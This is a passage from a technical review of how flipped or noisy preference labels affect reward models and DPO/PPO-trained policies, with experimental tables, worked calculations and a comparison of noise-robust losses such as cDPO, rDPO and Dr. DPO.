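The usual test flips the labels of easy and difficult pairs at the same rate. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) argues that real error rates vary with difficulty. In one of its examples, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one answer moves it to 2 PM, so annotators should rarely get it wrong. In another, one answer offers practical help and the other offers reassurance, and annotators may well disagree.

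Wu tried two uneven patterns, flipping either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a near-tie should do little harm. However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas annotators who struggle with close pairs still get many of them right. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check.

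### A scaling study with 300,000 noisy labels

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a more natural kind of noise. It also avoids errors in the test labels, because the same 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labels the training pairs and scores the results. The dataset has 300,000 comparisons, from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. In the clean version, the answer with the higher gold score always wins, while in the noisy version the Bradley-Terry formula sets each answer's chance of winning, so most errors fall on pairs with similar scores. The two versions differ on 33.6% of the labels.

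The researchers trained reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels of each kind. They tested each model on answers to 128 new prompts using best-of-N selection, in which the reward model scores N answers and the highest-scoring one is selected. They measured how far the selected answer's gold score exceeded the average, using whichever N gave the best result. Developers have no gold scorer for choosing N, so they would probably gain less in practice.

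With clean labels, the gain closely followed the curve a + b√(log M), where M is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The table shows the fit as R², which is 1 when every point lies on the curve. In the second method, exponential tilting, the researchers reweighted the sampled answers by their learned rewards to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty.

| Reward model | Method | R², clean labels | R², noisy labels |
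|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| | Exponential tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Best-of-N | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| | Exponential tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 |

The curve kept its shape under noise, though the fit was looser. Curves proportional to M or √M still fitted much worse, with R² below 0.54 and 0.78 respectively. For the smaller model, a curve based on log M fitted slightly better than one based on √(log M). The researchers suggest that it takes more labels for the noise to average out and the predicted curve to emerge.

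These figures do not measure how much the noise reduced reward. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each version, so the noisy curve could be much lower than the clean one and still have a high R².

The shape of the curve may also help explain why noise can do so little harm. If the 33.6% were random flips, 300,000 noisy labels would be equivalent to about 32,000 clean ones. Losing nearly 90% of the data in this way would lower √(log M) by only 9%. Noise concentrated on close pairs should do even less harm. By the same reasoning, noise does more harm when a developer has a small dataset, because each extra label helps more.

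Wu also used best-of-N selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selected answers with the model trained without added flips. When that model also selected the answers, their score rose by 0.335, but this figure is biased in its favour because the same model selected and scored the answers. Answers selected by the model trained on 50% flips scored no better than answers picked at random. That model's own scores for its selections kept rising as N grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

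## Testing DPO and PPO policies with flipped labels

A reward model that ranks pairs correctly is only a step towards a policy that writes good answers, so researchers also test how noise affects the policy itself. They flip some labels, train on them and judge the resulting policy. Policies look much more fragile than reward models when the labels are already close to useless. In one study, a ten-point rise in the flip rate under those conditions lowered the win rate by up to 30 points. The losses are much smaller at the error rates that agreement figures suggest.

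### A noise curve for DPO

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the most systematic test. The researchers fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to reply in Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on human labels for the same task, labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then corrupted 5% to 50% of these labels and trained the policy on the resulting data with DPO.

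Their win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold model scores the trained policy's answer above the starting model's. A win rate of 50% means training did not improve the policy's answers. They trained 5 to 10 policies per setting, each with a different random seed.

They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- The random generator flips every label with the same probability.
- The margin-dependent generator chooses the better answer with probability σ(gap/γ), so it errs mostly on close pairs. A larger γ means more errors.
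- The Gaussian generator adds a random number to each answer's gold score and prefers the answer with the higher total.

On the summaries, γ = 0.9 gives an overall error rate of 20%. At this setting, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets the wrong label 36% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 4 gets the wrong label 1% of the time. The random generator mislabels each of these pairs 20% of the time.

With all three, added noise did more damage when more labels were already flipped. Below a flip rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model at a flip rate of 45%, but did slightly worse than it at 50%.

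Gao and colleagues describe alignment as "highly sensitive" to noise based on the steep part of the curve. But the only full ten-point step above 40% noise is from 40% to 50%, and at 50% the labels carry no information.

The formula for the best policy predicts much the same shape. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that clean labels always name the better answer. With unlimited labels and a flip rate of ε, DPO then learns a reward gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is the cap on gaps derived earlier. If the starting model writes two answers equally often, the trained policy's odds of writing the better one are

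((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β)

Gao and colleagues used a β of 0.5, which makes the exponent 2.

| Flip rate | How often the policy writes the better answer | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | – |
| 10% | 98.8% | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 94.1% | 4.7 points |
| 30% | 84.5% | 9.6 points |
| 40% | 69.2% | 15.3 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 19.2 points |

These percentages are not win rates, but they follow the same pattern, falling by less than ten points per step up to 30% and by about 20 points in the last step. The formula does not predict harm at 50%, because the best fit to random labels is the starting model. A real policy trained on a limited number of random labels probably memorises some of them and drifts from the starting model in random directions, most of which make the text worse.

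Training may still have helped with 45% of the labels flipped because the dataset was large. Four pairs for each of the 93,000 training examples would give about 370,000 pairs of summaries. At that noise level, the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule makes their labels equivalent to about 3,700 clean ones, which is still a usable dataset.

### Two kinds of noise, not three

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three generators at the same error rate, and concluded that the rate of noise matters more than its type. But the experiment effectively compares only two types of noise, random flips and errors on close pairs. The logistic and normal curves have almost the same shape, so the margin-dependent and Gaussian generators make nearly the same errors on the same pairs once their overall error rates match.

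Even so, the result is unexpected, since errors on near-ties should do less harm. The gold model's judgment of a new answer ignores the size of the difference, which may hide some of this advantage, and 95% confidence intervals from 5 to 10 runs could also hide a modest difference. All three generators also make errors that favour no particular kind of answer beyond what the gold scores explain, so the finding does not cover annotators who all prefer long answers.

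### Where real datasets fall on the curve

Gao and colleagues collected published error rates to show how noisy real labels are. The rates ranged from 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Wang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' paper for a usual range of 20% to 40%.

These are rates of disagreement with other judges. By the earlier formula, they correspond to flip rates of 11% to 24.5% if both sides err equally often, and 19% to 37% if the reference judges never err. Either way, most of the range is on the flatter part of the curve, and the drop of 20 to 30 points comes at higher flip rates.

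The error rates on the horizontal axis also include more than annotator mistakes, because the experiment counts any disagreement with the gold scores as an error. With γ = 1, the margin-dependent generator is the Bradley-Terry model. Interpolating between the settings that Gao and colleagues list gives an error rate for this model of about 21% for the summaries and 29% for the conversations. Annotators who behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would have these error rates even if they never made a slip.

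The gold model was trained on fallible human labels, and it both labels the training pairs and scores the final answers. If it has learned to overrate confident summaries, a policy that learns the same bias will score higher for it. The gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent before the researchers flip some of them, which probably makes them easier to learn than labels from several people with different tastes.

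### DPO and PPO on film reviews

Chowdhury and colleagues tested PPO as well as DPO, on a much easier task. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens of a film review and trained it to continue the review positively. The true reward was the score of a sentiment classifier. The model wrote four reviews for each opening, which make six pairs. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training. They then flipped each label with a probability of 40%.

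| Method and training | Average score, no flips | Average score, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 200 steps | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| DPO, 400 steps | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 600 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DPO, 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The final DPO policy's reviews had an average score of 0.88, and Chowdhury and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.32. That is about the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly every review must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. The policy therefore wrote enthusiastic reviews about 88% of the time and negative ones about 12% of the time, rather than consistently writing slightly lukewarm ones. For PPO, the negative share was about 22%. With clean labels, policies trained by either method wrote hardly any negative reviews.

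The share of the training gain that each policy kept depends on the starting model's score, which is missing from the comparison. A reasonable guess is 0.5, because IMDb, the source of the reviews, has equal numbers of positive and negative ones. If the starting score was 0.5, DPO kept 78% of its gain and PPO kept 57%. If it was 0.6, the shares were 72% and 46%.

These results are not strong enough evidence that PPO tolerates noise less well than DPO. DPO's score moved by 0.21 between 200 and 400 steps, twice the final difference between the methods. The amount of training also differed, since DPO ran for 1,000 steps on the labels, while PPO needed 1,000 steps for its reward model and then a full pass over the prompts. In theory the flips should affect both methods equally, because they have the same optimum. PPO has an additional source of error, because its reward model must score reviews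 unlike those in the labelled pairs, but this experiment can't separate that effect from ordinary variation between runs.

Flipping 40% of the labels did surprisingly little damage, given that the sample-size rule makes these 10,000 labels equivalent to only 400 clean ones. But positive reviews are easy to tell from negative ones, a single feature decides the reward, and the researchers had removed the closest pairs. A policy learning what makes advice helpful has none of these advantages.

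### DPO on Anthropic's human labels

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) flipped labels in HH-RLHF and trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO. They measured preference accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the policy's implied reward is higher for the answer the annotator preferred. The results are directly comparable with those for reward models, which use the same measure.

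The last column of the table adds the errors already in the dataset, using the estimate of 24.5% from Anthropic's agreement rate.

| Added flips | Preference accuracy | Share of gain over chance kept | Estimated total flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 100% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 90% | 30% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 83% | 35% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 63% | 40% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 38% | 45% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and going from 20% to 40% lowered it by another 6.1. The decline steepened in the same way on the summaries, although here the labels come from people. At 40%, the policy had lost most of the ranking accuracy it had gained from DPO.

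With unlimited labels, random flips rarely change which answer ranks higher, so the performance loss must come mainly from having too few labels, memorising some of the wrong ones, or both. In theory, flipping 40% of HH-RLHF's training labels has the same effect as keeping only about 6,400 of them, unflipped.

Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare the policy's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. The policy won 54.4% of the time with no added flips and 49.0% with 40% of the labels flipped. This 5.4-point drop is weak evidence that flipped labels harm the policy, because a modified version of DPO in the same table won five points more often with 40% flipped than with none. The added flips probably did not cause that improvement, so the drop may also have another cause.

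In a further experiment, on film reviews, flipped labels slowed training. With 10% and 30% of labels flipped, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grew more slowly over the same single pass through the data. This fits the prediction that random flips act rather like a larger β. The prediction that developers can't fully undo the effect by lowering β also held at a flip rate of 40%.

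### More recent models and a cleaner dataset

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the UltraFeedback dataset. They treated the preference probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and mixed each one with the probability of the opposite preference, which on average has the same effect as flipping labels. They then used both the reward model and GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

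| Measure | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, judged by the reward model | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Average reward | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Win rate, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the win rate in the first row barely changed, but the average reward of the same answers fell by 17%. A win rate counts only whether an answer beats its rival, so it doesn't change when an answer gets worse but still wins, or when a losing answer loses by more.

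The table does not include the policy before DPO, so its score on each of these measures is unknown. In the 60% column, most labels name the worse answer, so the resulting policy was presumably no better than the one DPO started from. If so, training with 30% flips kept at most 80% of the gain by the first measure, 69% by the second and 55% by the third. These limits differ by up to 25 points depending on the measure, and the lowest comes from the judge that played no part in making the labels.

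The same researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to turn public-health priorities into reward functions, which are used to choose the mothers who receive phone calls from a health programme in India. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 55% to 45%. The win rates of two noise-resistant methods rose by about 15 and 29 points when the labels became noisier, so chance probably explains much of this result.

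Im and Li used statements about model behaviour, which contain few label errors, whereas they note that HH-RLHF may already contain 25–30% noise. They raised the flip rate in steps of five percentage points up to 50% and averaged ten runs, and accuracy followed the curve their theorem predicts.

The shape was similar for DPO and for two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. It was also similar when the errors fell mainly on uncertain pairs, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding about noise types. Im and Li found the same pattern in simulations with 200 to 2,000 artificial data points, where more data or better-separated classes made the flat part longer. However, all of these experiments measure ranking, not the quality of written answers.

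### The results on a common footing

Shen and colleagues concluded that flipped labels don't affect reward models until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, while Gao and colleagues call policies highly sensitive to flipped labels. The two claims conflict much less when both sets of results are expressed as the share of the training gain that remains.

| Experiment | Measure | Kept at 30% flips | Kept at 40% flips |
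|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, reward models | Accuracy, median of 16 results | 76%, if peak accuracy is 70% | – |
| Wu (2026), small reward model | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | 74% | – |
| Wu and colleagues, DPO | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | 63% | 38% |
| Kim and colleagues, DPO | Three measures of answer quality | At most 55–80% | – |
| Gao and colleagues, DPO | Win rate against the starting model | – | About 50–75% |
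| Chowdhury and colleagues, DPO | Sentiment score | – | 78%, if the start is 0.5 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, PPO | Sentiment score | – | 57%, if the start is 0.5 |

The range for Gao and colleagues is a rough reconstruction. It assumes that the policy trained on clean labels wins 90% of the time and the one trained on random labels wins 50%. A drop of 20 to 30 points between 40% and 50% flipped labels then puts the win rate at 70% to 80% when 40% of the labels are flipped.

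Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different parts of one curve. Shen and colleagues describe what happens with up to 30% or 40% of labels flipped, and the 30-point drop happens after that. Win rates against the starting model also begin higher than reward-model accuracy, so the same proportional loss is a larger drop in percentage points.

The two HH-RLHF rows give the best direct comparison because they use the same dataset and the same kind of accuracy. DPO kept a smaller share of its gain than Wu's reward model did, by 5, 3 and 11 percentage points at 10%, 20% and 30% added flips, as one would expect if DPO memorises wrong labels more readily. But the two models differ in size and design, each comparison covers a single dataset, and the gap is small compared with the difference that the choice of measure made for Phi-3-mini.

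The experiments also start with different amounts of label noise. Before any flips, labels from a gold scorer have no errors by that scorer's standard, while HH-RLHF labels already have many. This could explain why the HH-RLHF policy kept the smallest share in the table.

### Why the figures may not carry over to the largest models

The policies in these experiments have between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters. Only one, a version of GPT-2, was trained with PPO, and only at a single flip rate. Gao and colleagues expect their curve to hold for PPO and other models because the methods optimise essentially the same objective, but they do not test this. None of the experiments resembles frontier model training, where developers combine several kinds of feedback and may collect new labels as the policy improves.

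Larger models could be more or less robust to flipped labels. The smallest model that Im and Li tested was the least robust. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF without adding any flips and report that ordinary DPO improved the win rate by 22% for GPT-2 Large and 46% for Llama 2 7B, although a different judge scored each model. But a larger network can also memorise more wrong labels, and repeated passes over a small dataset allow this.

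Fresh labels could also improve or worsen the outcome. They would let later rounds correct what the policy learned from earlier labeling mistakes. But as the policy improves, its answers may become harder to tell apart, and annotators make more errors on close pairs. An experiment with a fixed dataset can't show which effect is larger.

### Whether reward-model accuracy predicts policy quality

Testing a reward model takes far fewer resources than training a policy and judging its answers, so developers would like the reward model's test results to predict the quality of the policy's answers. Chowdhury and colleagues report a strong correlation between a policy's accuracy on clean pairs and the average reward of its answers. Their theory partly explains this correlation. They prove upper limits on the shortfall in true reward and on the shortfall in the average implied gap between better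 and worse answers, and both limits shrink at roughly the same rate as labels accumulate. The explanation is only partial because the shortfalls themselves need not shrink together, and because an average gap is not the same as accuracy.

The link between accuracy and win rate looks weaker on human labels. Wu and colleagues report both measures for eight policies, trained with DPO and three modified versions of it, each with 0% and 40% of labels flipped. The correlation across the eight policies is about 0.4, which could easily be due to chance with so few policies. The policy with the highest win rate, 61.7%, had an accuracy of 58.8%. Ordinary DPO without added flips was almost five points more accurate, but its win rate was seven points lower.

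Accuracy can mislead because it gives every pair equal weight, while a policy under a weak KL penalty concentrates on whatever the reward model ranks first. The four summaries in the earlier example have true scores of 0 (weak), 2 (fair), 4 (good) and 5 (excellent), and two reward models could each rank four of the six pairs correctly.

| Reward model's ranking, best first | Accuracy | True score of the top summary |
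|---|---|---|
| Excellent, weak, good, fair | 67% | 5 |
| Fair, excellent, good, weak | 67% | 2 |

The two models have identical accuracy. With a small β, the first produces a policy that nearly always writes the excellent summary, while the second produces one that writes the fair summary, which scores below the starting model's average of 2.75.

Accuracy also depends on the pairs in the test set, which usually come from an earlier model. A reward model can rank those pairs well and still give its highest scores to kinds of answers that annotators never saw. PPO then moves the policy towards those answers.

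Reward-model accuracy is a relatively good guide to the policy's behaviour when labels are flipped at random, because random flips mostly reverse pairs that were close to begin with and don't favour any particular kind of answer. That may be why Chowdhury and colleagues found a strong correlation on film reviews. To compare two sets of labels without training a policy, a developer can have each reward model pick the best of several new answers to the same prompts, then ask people which picks they prefer. This gives a closer estimate of the policy's eventual behaviour than accuracy does.

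## Choosing a remedy for noisy labels

Developers can deal with randomly flipped labels by buying more labels, removing or correcting doubtful ones, or changing the loss. Labelling new pairs is usually safest because it requires no estimate of the flip rate and no second model whose mistakes could enter the data. Some of the other remedies work better under particular conditions, but each relies on an assumption about the noise, and several make things worse when that assumption is false.

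### New pairs or repeat labels

A developer who can afford three labels can have three annotators judge one pair and take the majority choice, or collect one label for each of three pairs. The estimated flip rate for InstructGPT's screened annotators is 16.4%, and at that rate a majority of three is wrong 7.2% of the time. An error rate of ε multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², so each noisy label is equivalent to (1 − 2ε)² clean ones.

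| Purchase | Error rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels on one pair, majority choice | 7.2% | 0.73 |
| One label on each of three pairs | 16.4% | 3 × 0.452 = 1.36 |

The three new pairs are worth nearly twice as much. Majority voting discards the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 vote, but using the vote counts only raises the first figure to 0.76. New pairs are also worth more at every other flip rate. Majority voting compares best when the flip rate is close to one half, and even then three votes are worth only 2.25 single labels.

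This assumes that a new pair costs nothing beyond the judgement. If experts have to write the prompts, repeat labels are the better purchase once a pair costs more than about 2.2 times as much to obtain as to judge. Repeat labels also make sense when a developer has run out of prompts, because a majority vote raises the worth of each existing pair from 0.45 to 0.73.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover as many pairs as possible, although their data showed that majority votes were more accurate. The calculation supports that choice for training data. Repeat labels are more useful in test sets, because errors in test labels lower a model's measured accuracy by an unknown amount.

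### Filtering out doubtful labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the least reliable labels generally made their reward models less accurate. Their annotators recorded each choice on a nine-point confidence scale. For each annotator, the researchers worked out the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' own choices 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the annotators with the poorest agreement did not help either.

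If half the labels have a flip rate (ε) of 10% and the other half 30%, the average of 1 − 2ε is 0.6. Ordinary training weights all labels equally, so the value of the full dataset depends on this average. For every two labels, keeping both is equivalent to having 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 clean labels, while dropping the noisier one leaves the equivalent of 0.64. If the noisier half instead has a flip rate of 40%, keeping both is equivalent to only 0.50 clean labels, so dropping the noisier one is better. The two options break even when the noisier half has a flip rate of about 33%. Weighting each label in proportion to its 1 − 2ε is better than either option, giving the equivalent of 0.80 clean labels in the first case and 0.68 in the second, but the developer then has to know which half each label belongs to.

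Gao and colleagues had more success with a filter based on their gold reward model. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gap between each pair's gold scores into a confidence between 0.5 and 1, and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only pairs with a gap of at least 1.39. The filter removed more than half the data, and they did not replace the dropped pairs, because new pairs are expensive in practice.

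When errors fell mainly on close pairs, the 0.8 threshold improved the policy's win rate on both tasks and at every noise level tested. It didn't help with random flips, because the filter measures only how close a pair is, regardless of which answer is labeled as better. Random flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones, so filtering left the error rate unchanged. A threshold of 0.99 did harm with all types of noise because it left too little data.

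The results from Stiennon and colleagues and from Gao and colleagues are compatible. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues had several times as many, so losing half would do less harm. The gold scores also probably measured how close two answers were better than an annotator's stated confidence would. Near-ties may do additional harm in DPO because its loss doesn't distinguish a barely preferred answer from a clearly better one.

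Outside such an experiment, developers need a substitute for the gold reward model. A substitute trained on the same noisy labels may be most confident about pairs that differ superficially. If it has learned to reward length, the filter will keep the pairs in which one answer is much longer and discard the pairs that could have corrected the mistake. Developers can check for this before training by comparing the length and format of the retained and discarded pairs.

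### Letting a reward model correct labels

A reward model can also reverse labels, as the committee of eight did for Anthropic's dataset. Reversing every label that a single model contradicts replaces the labels with the model's predictions, so it helps only if the model is right more often than the annotators. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the model is right on 75% of pairs, this would lower label accuracy from 80% to 75%.

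Reversing only the labels that a reward model confidently contradicts is safer than reversing every label it contradicts. If 20% of labels are wrong, the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators', and the model is right 95% of the time when it is very confident, then about 83% of the labels it confidently contradicts are wrong. At 75% accuracy, only about 43% are. The model must not have been trained on the labels it is checking, because a model that has memorised a wrong label will agree with it.

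Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combine automatic reversal with a small amount of human labelling.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels.
2. The researchers sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label. The sorted gaps form a curve with a steep section at each end.
3. They find the gap at which the steep section of strongly supported labels ends. If it is 2 points, they reverse every label that the reward model contradicts by more than 2 points.
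4. People label the pairs that come next, where the model contradicts GPT-4o less strongly.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the GPT-4o labels that the old model supported. The process then starts again from the sorting step.

Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's dataset raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy by only about one point on Anthropic's data and about two on the summaries.

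Automatic reversal contributed little by itself. Over five rounds without human labels, accuracy on Anthropic's data started at 75.0% and stayed between 73.5% and 75.7%. Human labels also did little without the extra weight on them and the stricter selection of GPT-4o's labels. Accuracy after five rounds was then 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The benefit therefore depends on settings that a developer would have to tune.

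The accuracy figures for Anthropic's data are surprisingly high, since random errors in a quarter of the test labels would limit any model to about 75%. The human labels in this experiment were presumably cleaner or more predictable than those in the original dataset, so the 89.6% accuracy is not comparable with the 67% that Wu's reward model achieved.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's. On Anthropic's data, the policy trained on the corrected labels won 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the one trained only on human labels and 49.2% for the one trained on GPT-4o's labels. On the summaries, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.2%. The corrected labels' advantage over human labels is just over two points on both datasets, and could be chance, since there are no error bars. There is stronger evidence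 that a few well-chosen human labels can repair an AI's labels. GPT-4o's mistakes are likely to follow patterns that a reward model can learn to recognise from human corrections, whereas correcting one person's random slip doesn't help find others.

### Why stronger regularisation did not help

Gao and colleagues tried to limit the learning of wrong labels with two general defences. They raised the KL penalty, β, and increased dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Raising β did not reduce the damage and sometimes lowered the win rate further on the summaries, while increasing dropout clearly did harm.

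The failure of the KL penalty fits the theory. Random flips already act somewhat like a larger β, so raising β worsens the shrinkage, and lowering β undoes only part of it.

A lower β does help with a different kind of bad data. Wu and colleagues put poor answers into the supervised fine-tuning data and left the preference labels unchanged. On film reviews, when all of these answers were poor, DPO did better with a β of 0.01 than with 0.1. A lower β lets the trained policy move further from the reference policy, which makes sense when the reference policy is bad. Developers should therefore find out whether the fine-tuning answers or the preference labels are at fault before they adjust β.

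### Correcting the DPO loss for a known flip rate

Changing the loss takes only a few lines of code and no new data. Let p be the probability of the recorded label under the policy's implied rewards. The ordinary DPO loss for that label is L = −log p, and the loss for the opposite label would be L′ = −log(1 − p).

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, described in 2023, treats each label as having a probability ε of being wrong. Its loss is a weighted average:

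(1 − ε)L + εL′

This is label smoothing, a standard technique for classifiers, which removes the incentive for extreme confidence. With ε at 0.2, the loss on a single label is lowest when p is 80%, so even if the model memorises the label, training on it will not raise the implied reward gap above 1.39.

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues, aims to make the noisy loss equal the clean loss on average. Take a loss of the form aL + bL′ and let L and L′ refer to the correct label and its opposite. A correct label, which has probability 1 − ε, contributes aL + bL′. A flipped one swaps the two terms and contributes aL′ + bL. The average is

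[(1 − ε)a + εb]L + [(1 − ε)b + εa]L′

For this to equal L, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives the rDPO loss:

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 20%, a is 1.33 and b is −0.33. If the correct answer has an implied advantage of 1 point, the clean loss is 0.313. The rDPO loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 ≈ 0.313, the same as the clean loss.

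The methods differ in how strongly each label pushes the policy towards the answer it marks as preferred. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this weight is 1 − p for DPO, 1 − p − ε for cDPO and 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO, where p is the probability of the labelled preference under the policy's implicit reward and ε is the assumed rate of flipped labels. At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1 − p, 0.8 − p and about 1.33 − p, so cDPO pushes the policy away from the marked answer when p is above 0.8.

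| Probability the policy gives the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every label, including the wrong ones. It works because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the extra push goes in the right direction on average.

With unlimited labels, the weights determine what each method learns. Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer B and 20% of the labels are flipped.

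| Loss | Learned preference for B | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 80% | 1.39 |
| DPO on noisy labels | 68% | 0.75 |
| cDPO on noisy labels | 61% | 0.44 |
| rDPO on noisy labels | 80% | 1.39 |

cDPO shrinks the gap further, as if someone had flipped another fifth of the labels. rDPO restores it exactly.

If the network memorises individual labels, rDPO becomes the riskiest of the three. DPO's weight fades to zero as the policy becomes certain, while rDPO's never falls below 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%. On a pair with a single label, the rDPO loss therefore has no minimum and keeps falling as the reward gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed limit, but those of a large network trained for several passes may not. The individual losses also vary more as noise increases. Per point of reward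 gap, the standard deviation of the rDPO loss is 0.67 at a flip rate of 20% and 2.4 at 40%.

Overestimating ε makes the problem worse. If ε exceeds the share of labels favouring the less popular answer (32% in the example), rDPO drives the gap towards infinity even with unlimited labels. Estimating ε from an agreement rate can cause this, because the estimate includes the Bradley-Terry choices that rDPO's ε leaves out. Agreement on Anthropic's dataset suggests a flip rate of about 24.5%, but when Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 10% to 40% there, 10% worked best.

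### Losses that need no flip rate

Symmetric losses tolerate random flips without an estimate of ε. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and the opposite label always add up to the same constant, as with 1 − p, since (1 − p) + p = 1. Flipping labels at random then multiplies the average loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant, which leaves the minimum where it was. This is why the proof by Nishimori and colleagues that flips preserve rankings works for symmetric losses. The logistic loss, −log p, is not symmetric because it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate the average.

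Dr. DPO, the method that Wu and colleagues propose (short for "distributionally robustifying DPO"), turns out to be closely related. It replaces the average loss with

−β′ log E[p^(1/β′)]

where E is the average over the labels and β′ is a new setting, separate from the KL penalty. At the default β′ of 1, this is the negative logarithm of the average p. Making it as small as possible means making the average of 1 − p as small as possible, so over a whole dataset the default version has the same minimum as the symmetric loss above.

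Dr. DPO multiplies each label's DPO weight by p^(1/β′) divided by its average. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two labels, a correct one with log p = −0.1 and a flipped one with log p = −1. At a β′ of 0.1, the multipliers are about 2 and 0, so the method almost ignores the flipped label. At the default β′ of 1, they are 1.42 and 0.58.

Dr. DPO gives less weight to the examples that the model fits worst. Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case, although standard distributionally robust training gives those examples more weight. Reducing their weight helps when the labels are wrong, but the model may also fit a correct label on an unusual question badly, and it then learns too little from that label. A symmetric loss discards information about how strong a preference is. If 68% of the labels on a pair favor B, the loss is lowest when the policy gives B a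 100% chance of being preferred, so the reward gaps no longer reflect how many people would choose each answer.

### How the corrected losses performed

Chowdhury and colleagues compared DPO, cDPO and rDPO on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped and on Anthropic's dataset without added flips. Wu and colleagues added Dr. DPO and tested all four on Anthropic's dataset. The first row of the table shows average sentiment scores, the next two show improvements in win rate over the starting model, and the rest show win rates against the preferred replies in the dataset.

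| Source | Test | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Film reviews, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | – |
| | GPT-2 Large, no added flips | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% | – |
| | Llama 2 7B, no added flips | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, no added flips | 54.4% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| | Pythia-2.8B, 40% flips | 49.0% | 45.7% | 53.5% | 61.7% |
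| | Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 53.5% | 60.5% | 63.7% |

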